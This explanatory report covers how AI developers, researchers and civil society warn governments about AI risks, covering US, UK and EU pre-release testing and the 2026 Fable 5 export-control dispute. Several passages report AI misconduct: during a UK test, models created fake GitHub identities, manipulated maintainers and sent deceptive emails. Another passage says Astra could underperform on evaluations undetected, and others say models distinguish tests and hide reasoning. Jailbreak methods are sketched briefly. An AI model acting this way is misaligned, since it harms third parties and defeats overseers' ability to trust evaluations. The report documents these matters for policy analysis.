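# How companies, civil society and technical experts warn governments about AI risks and shape AI deployment

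## Why governments need outsiders to warn them about AI

Governments learn most of what they know about advanced AI from people who do not work for them. A few companies build the most capable systems, and their staff, along with academics, independent testers and non-profit groups, usually notice problems before officials do. An early warning is information about an AI danger that reaches someone able to act before serious harm occurs. Most routes for such a warning begin outside government. The same companies and groups also advise and lobby governments on AI rules, and they settle many practical questions about who may use a new model and for what.

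Much of the worry concerns frontier models, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time (the threshold varies by law). A developer is a company that trains AI models. A bank that uses another company's model for customer service is a user, not a developer, and may know little more about the model than the public does.

### What each group can see

Developers have the most information about their AI models. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that a developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company. Developers also hold logs of what customers ask their models to do, and their own security analyses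 provide evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

Outsiders cannot study the leading AI models by building their own copies, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Testing the public products gives outsiders only limited information, because the leading companies have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell.

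Governments can lack information about an AI model that its developer has before training begins. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company already knows when it starts a large training run: the expected dates, the amount of computing power, the make-up of the data (including whether it contains biological sequences), the expected level of ability and the site of the data centre. As recently as a year before the paper appeared, governments first learned of powerful new models from company blog posts. Advance notice would give testers time to prepare. It would also let officials check whether a company's account is consistent, because a model's capability depends fairly predictably on computing power, data and training time. For example, officials should ask why a company expects a modest model from an enormous training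 run.

A developer that speaks to government early can earn trust and influence over later rules, and perhaps help from national cyber agencies against spies. But Belfield expects companies to worry that disclosing dates and computing budgets would reveal their costs and release plans to rivals, and notes an allegation that openness about training data could give copyright holders evidence for lawsuits. A firm that holds a model back for more tests may also lose customers to a less careful one. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that dangerous abilities tend to rise along with general ability, so a company that reports one also reveals to its competitors how good its new model is. Those competitors may then skimp on safety to catch up.

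Employees know much of what their company knows, sometimes including a warning that managers have decided to withhold. They can lose their careers by speaking out, and few stand to gain much.

The technical community is a looser category, made up of academic researchers, independent evaluators, security researchers and standards engineers, whoever employs them. Its members can compare different companies' models, and some have expertise that a software company may lack, such as in chemistry or disease. They also find jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. They don't always need privileged access to do this. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Security researchers have a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell those who can fix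 a flaw and give them time to act before publishing it. A good find brings recognition and sometimes paid work. Outside testers risk losing access, because they mostly need the developer's permission to examine more than the public product.

Civil society covers non-profit groups, unions, campaigners and consumer bodies outside government and business. These groups hear from people whom AI has harmed, and some harms come to light only when people use a system. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models then made errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Staff on a complaints line might have noticed a problem that the test scores did not reveal. An alarming story can bring a campaign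 group members and donations, but an inaccurate one damages its credibility. These groups usually lack the technical access to show why a harm happened.

Governments do have their own specialists. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

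CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On its official page of the same name, NIST describes the center as industry's primary point of contact in the US government, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The new name matches the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

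These bodies narrow the gap, but they still depend on the companies to give them access. NIST announced that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release testing, in which a government body or outside evaluator examines a model before the public can use it. CAISI is also small. In November 2026, ABC News called it "tiny" in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

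### The four parts of an early warning system

Officials who deal with floods and storms have worked on warnings for far longer than anyone in AI. Their standard definition of an *early warning system* comes from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and has four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring of the hazard, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. If one fails, the whole system can fail. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) uses the same four elements, gives them equal weight, and counts technological accidents among the hazards such a system can cover.

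All four have counterparts in AI. Knowledge of the risk means understanding what could go wrong, and how badly. For example, the private company Scale has published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry.

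Monitoring AI includes testing each new model for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested their models, could not rule out that they would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon, and released them with additional safeguards.

Outsiders communicate their findings to people who can use them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Days later, the White House finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The president had set his team to work in June, before the disclosures, but they gave officials a concrete case.

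Preparedness is probably the least developed of the four. In May 2026 NIST brought more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to a workshop on handling AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists basic work still to be done, including updating the guidelines for responding to an incident and dividing responsibility more clearly between the company that builds a model, the company that deploys it and the people who use it.

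Warnings about AI differ from warnings about natural disasters in two ways. First, UNDRR expects an official source to issue the warning, as a weather service does for a storm. AI has no equivalent service, and in the summer of 2026 the news came from the companies whose tools had done the damage. Second, a clean test result for an AI model is weaker evidence of safety than a low reading on a flood gauge. A gauge doesn't change the height of the river, but Bengio and colleagues find that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

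### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that policy debates often treat as one. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It does not need a triggering event, and everyone involved both gives and receives information. An incident report is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has happened, normally sent because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage, often done under time pressure and mostly by the developer's own engineers,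 lawyers and security staff.

Suppose a developer's engineers discover a jailbreak that makes their model explain how to attack a water plant. If they tell other companies about it so that those companies can check their own models, they are sharing information. If an attacker then uses the jailbreak against a real plant and the law counts that as a reportable event, the company must file an incident report with the authorities. Blocking the attacker's account, patching the model and helping the plant's operators recover are all part of incident response.

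The distinction matters because a rule designed for one activity can damage another. Companies share candidly only while they trust that it will not lead to a penalty or a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum argues that they will sensibly share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report. It proposes leaving near misses and odd signals to voluntary channels and reserving formal reports for events that meet a precise definition, since too many minor reports could make the serious ones hard to spot. It adds that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond.

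Some of this advice suits the Frontier Model Forum's members, since a company facing a reporting duty would ask for narrow definitions and unhurried deadlines anyway. The point about capacity is harder to attribute to self-interest, and the gaps raised at NIST's workshop support it. If near misses are still reported only voluntarily, much of the warning that comes before anyone is hurt will depend on companies' goodwill, a consequence the Forum does not dwell on.

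Legislators have begun to require some disclosures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Both laws require developers of the most powerful models to report certain serious incidents.

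### Where the idea came from

The phrase "early warning" entered the debate over frontier models largely through developers. In May 2023 Google DeepMind published *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a post introducing a paper on model evaluation that Shevlane, one of its researchers, had written with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and non-profit groups. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test whether a model has abilities that could cause extreme harm, such as skill in cyberattacks or in deceiving people, and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully.

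The testing would start with smaller or earlier models, which might give early warning of what a bigger one would do. It would continue at intervals during training and again before release, when outside researchers and auditors would join in. Worrying results could delay or stop the training run, or change the plan for release, and the developer would report them to other companies and to regulators. The paper acknowledged that tests on small models give no hint of abilities that appear only at larger scale, and that a model might behave well because it recognises the test. It also called on policymakers to make outside audits compulsory for highly capable models.

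Governments took up much of the testing but did not require it. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. They would also share information about risks with governments, civil society and academics, and make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

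In May 2024 sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and France's Mistral, made more exact promises than before by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others joined later. Each company agreed to define in advance the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. The companies also agreed to explain publicly how they were doing this, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

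In practice, each company decides what to tell the government, with its release date and legal risks in mind. It has reasons to keep quiet about a danger that might lead to new rules, but it can also have reasons to speak up if it expects those rules to burden smaller rivals more. A government that relies on these companies for its knowledge risks regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry's interests over the public's. Yet it cannot stop listening to them, because the people who first learn that a model is dangerous mostly work for the company that would have to delay it, restrict it or pay for safeguards if the government acted.

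## Government testing of models before release

Testing lets officials check a developer's claims about a new model. The American and British governments test models before release, by agreement with developers. The European Union has legal powers to examine models, but developers do not need its approval to launch them there.

### How a test works

The developer first gives testers access to the model, often in more than one version. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testers with only that version could not tell whether the model lacked a skill or its safeguards had blocked the answer. CAISI's May 2026 agreements therefore allow developers to supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers use these models to learn what the model can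 do, and the version with full safeguards to learn how hard those safeguards are to bypass.

Testers also want documents, such as the developer's own test results and a description of its safeguards, so they can look for gaps and check the company's claims. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, less restricted variants of its models and some internal policy guidance, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

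The testers then set the model tasks. In cybersecurity, a task might be to find a flaw in a piece of software or break into a practice network. In biology and chemistry, specialists can grade the model's answers to questions that someone trying to build a weapon would ask. UK AISI also tests for skills that a model would need to evade human control, such as copying itself to other computers. Under the American rules of 2026, the testers can have up to 30 days. In less than a week they can do little more than run tests they already have, but with more time they can design new ones for that model.

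The developer gets back a list of weaknesses, ideally in time to fix them. In the same 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws in the released version, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

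The public may learn a lot about a test, or nothing at all. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research.

### The CAISI agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new agreements cover tests before and after release.

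CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations. That total does not show how many took place before a release, or how many led a company to change its plans. Chris Fall, who had just become CAISI's director, said in May that the new agreements would help it do more of this work, but six months later the center had no permanent leader.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump added a second route in June, focused on hacking. Under Executive Order 14409, officials must build a classified benchmark that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Three agencies share the work: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

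The NSA's director decides which models are covered, but must first consult several other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) lists them as the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore have to ask whether its model is covered without knowing the threshold.

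The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes. The framework lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who also get the model early.

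The 30 days run until the model goes to those partners, not until it goes on sale, so the government sees it first, the partners second and the public last. Early access gives the operators of power grids or banks a chance to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get a model that is good at finding them.

A draft in May allowed the window to last up to 90 days, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

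The order also creates a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work with the government to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The White House launched it that summer as Gold Eagle. Participation is also voluntary, but *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, from the law firm Steptoe, advises clients to decide in advance which flaws they would report to it and to keep records of what they tell federal agencies.

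A clause in the order bars reading it as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a scheme by order anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

### A request that was hard to refuse

The government intervened in a launch before the framework existed. On June 25, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that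 officials were approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI complied but objected to keeping the arrangement in the long term. It argued that keeping advanced tools from the people who defend computer systems leaves critical infrastructure more exposed.

The June order did not oblige OpenAI to agree. But earlier that month an export-control order from the Commerce Department had led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, so OpenAI knew that the government could do more than make requests. The day after the GPT-5.6 news, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026), which described the order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

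### What is known of the August framework

Officials finished the framework around the August 1 deadline and went through it with leading AI companies at the White House on August 4, but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, who described the framework to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

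In their account, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees have limited access, and Nolan takes "employees" to include the developer's own staff. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review and want models that are as close to release as possible.

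Officials who prefer to test near-final models see something very close to what customers will get, but the developer learns of any problems only after it has spent its money and planned a launch. Earlier tests, of the kind Shevlane and colleagues proposed, would reveal problems while the developer could still change course at little expense.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Nolan notes that this exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over their developers. The exemption matters more for American open models. A company can withdraw a closed model after launch but can't recall downloaded copies of an open one, so testing before release is most useful for the models that the framework excludes. Some developers of open models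 dislike the exemption because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

Even companies that attended the briefings were still unsure how to start a review, how long it would take and who would examine their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. By then, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret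 US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed very little.

On October 30 the government refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of withheld documents, which officials had to give the plaintiffs. The list includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited national security among its grounds for withholding the framework. But the June order had classified only the benchmark and the threshold, not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) had pointed out in August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

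The same list is good evidence that officials have used the process. It contains 28 messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17 that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The GPT-5.6 request also became public on June 25. The list does not name the models or the companies.

One review is public because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before release and called the review a "productive process". Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, covers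 the company's own tests and does not mention the government's. The public does not know what officials looked for, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI also relies on agreements with developers, and companies' delays after the Bletchley summit slowed its start. It now publishes more about its results than its American counterpart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute has tested. The report also gives evidence that safeguards are improving. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Success rates on tests of whether models can copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Legislators and rival companies can use such figures to see where the field is heading,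 even if the figures don't settle whether a particular model is safe to release.

The institute has also disclosed a test that went wrong. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had internet access, and key safeguards were switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there and sent deceptive emails. The institute's researchers did not fully understand why the models had strayed from the test environment, and they began building tighter network controls. Removing safeguards makes a test more informative but also more dangerous, so a government that wants to run such tests needs security strong enough for the added risk.

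British testing may also depend on US policy. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework stops companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to the most capable American models, which could also deprive the public of the fullest available account of them.

The EU's AI Office has powers that the American and British institutes lack. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including through access to source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took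 effect in August 2026. But the Act has no approval step, so it sets no fixed point for testing before launch. The American and British institutes can test models before launch, but only if developers agree.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary testing cite its speed. The White House had a framework two months after the order, whereas Altman told Axios that Congress still had not set the basic rules he had expected after testifying in 2023. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross expressed a similar preference, warning against overregulation and calling for closer work with industry to protect critical infrastructure and compete with China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

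Supporters of voluntary testing also point out that the NSA has classified knowledge about foreign hackers that no company has, and can test a model against it without publishing it. This is a good reason to involve the NSA, but not to prefer voluntary testing, since a compulsory scheme could use the same specialists.

The stronger argument is that testing depends on trust. A developer that hands over an unprotected copy of its most valuable product wants assurance that the results will not reach a rival or be used in court. If it fears punishment, it may give testers only what the law demands. The GPT-5.6 episode weakens this argument, because a company that agrees to testing for fear of an export-control order is not cooperating out of trust. It also lacks the written criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

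People who otherwise disagree have objected to unwritten rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to tech companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Nolan, criticised a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and to which customers, without legal authority or congressional oversight.

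Another argument for mandatory testing is that developers that expect a bad result have the most reason to decline a voluntary test. A developer that accepts one may also lose a month to a rival that doesn't, while a legal duty would impose the same delay on both. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the existing classified benchmark is the "scaffolding" a mandatory scheme would need, because it could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

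Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would go further than the order. None had become law by December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. Trahan has argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", and not in the national security apparatus.
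- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is the licensing that the June order disclaims.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

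Eighteen months is a long time at the current pace of development. GPT-6 Astra came out little more than two months after the dispute over GPT-5.6.

### What a test can miss

A law requiring companies to submit models would address the government's dependence on their goodwill, but it would not give the government enough skilled testers. CISA, one of the three agencies behind the classified benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center. The White House has proposed cutting the agency's budget by a further $700 million.

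Thirty days is also short for a model with many uses. Testers can confirm that a model has a dangerous skill by seeing it once, but they can't rule a skill out because they failed to find it. Users with better tools and more time may find it later, which is one reason CAISI's agreements also cover testing after release. The order's benchmark measures only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might not reach the threshold, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

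Models can be dangerous before release, because developers use them inside the company for weeks or months before selling them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the models involved was unreleased. A review of near-final models will miss such accidents unless officials also have a right to know what companies run internally.

The hardest limit on testing is how the model itself behaves during tests. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to deliberately underperform in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and by OpenAI's own measures Astra broke rules less often than the previous model. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that good results prove less when the model is aware it is being tested. UK AISI reported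 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. Testers who can't follow a model's reasoning are less likely to notice that it is holding back.

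## The April warning about Claude Mythos and the June recall of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. In June, after a report from Amazon, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two newer models of the same class, one of them already on sale to the public. The government lifted the controls 18 days later. Throughout those months, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to tell a dangerous jailbreak from a trivial one.

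### The April warning and Project Glasswing

Mythos could find unknown flaws in software that human specialists had examined for decades, and combine several of them into a working attack without help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic coordinated with US national security agencies and gave the model first to 12 American technology and financial firms, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The firms could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. About 40 more US software companies then joined, in consultation with the agencies.

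The warning reached people who could act on it and gave them a tool for doing so, though outside analysts have since disagreed about how large the leap in ability was. The warning also made foreign governments and businesses want the same protection, and deciding who could be trusted with Mythos soon caused friction. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, one newcomer was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The firm named in press reports denies any link to China.

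*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had access by early June. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Amazon had tested anything.

### One model, two releases

On June 9, a week after the president signed his order on voluntary testing, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards.

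The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. Because of this "safety margin", a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers will often produce only harmless material that the company had blocked as a precaution. A more serious jailbreak gives the user one specific kind of harmful help, and the most serious, a universal jailbreak, gives a wide range of it.

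Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. They had found some jailbreaks, but the company said that none was universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Anthropic's launch document recorded a jailbreak that UK AISI developed within hours and extended to longer, more autonomous tasks within days.

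The company and the government therefore had reason to expect more jailbreaks after the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection. But the company and the government had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak would have to be before Anthropic should withdraw the model.

### How Amazon's report reached the White House

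Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It supplied much of Anthropic's computing power, offered Claude models to its own cloud customers and belonged to Glasswing. It also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. An investor with that much at stake had little to gain from a shutdown, which makes it more likely that Amazon was sincerely worried, though it doesn't make the flaw any more serious.

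Amazon's researchers tested Fable within days of its launch and got it to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked for the test. Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the risk to banks.

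Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Herrera and Nolan, citing sources familiar with Amazon, report that Jassy stressed he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. What those companies told the government is not public.

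Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

The written order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, including the American defenders using Mythos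 5.

A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers Congress had not designed for AI systems the public uses over the internet.

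### Two accounts of the same flaw

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, called the finding narrow. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new frontier model.

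David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and still an adviser, gave its account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" issued the order after he refused. Sacks also used Anthropic's April warning against it, arguing that the company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a way around that weapon's safeguards unserious.

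The published evidence on the flaw's severity favours Anthropic, and officials have published none to the contrary. After two weeks of review with Amazon and the government, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, but so could all eight other models that Anthropic tested on that task. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said that the results were "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

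Some of this evidence comes from Anthropic, however. The company ran the comparison itself and gave Moussouris the report. It did not mention the exploit code in its first statement. It later described the episode as routine defensive work, but its own guidelines list writing exploits among the high-risk uses that Fable should block.

The two sides disagree less about the refusal than their language suggests. In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to act and the company left Fable online until the order came. Anthropic later fixed the flaw by training a new classifier, which stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. That took up to two weeks, so if officials really allowed 90 minutes, Anthropic could have complied in time only by withdrawing the model.

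The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Sacks denied that the company's earlier clashes with the administration, including one with the Pentagon, had played any role. If officials already distrusted Anthropic's control over who used Mythos, better evidence about the jailbreak might not have prevented the order.

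CAISI could have offered a more neutral judgement, but only Anthropic's account of its view is public. Anthropic said in its announcement of Fable's return that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Even if this is accurate, it describes the safeguards as a whole and does not show whether Amazon's finding was dangerous or the order was justified.

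### The reversal and Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Amodei played a smaller role. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this reduced friction.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable remained under the order, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, to users the government had approved. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was back on sale the next day.

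In the same announcement Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and tell the government about them, let officials test the fixes, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It will also take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order created.
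- It will set up teams for joint security research with the government and provide computing power for it.
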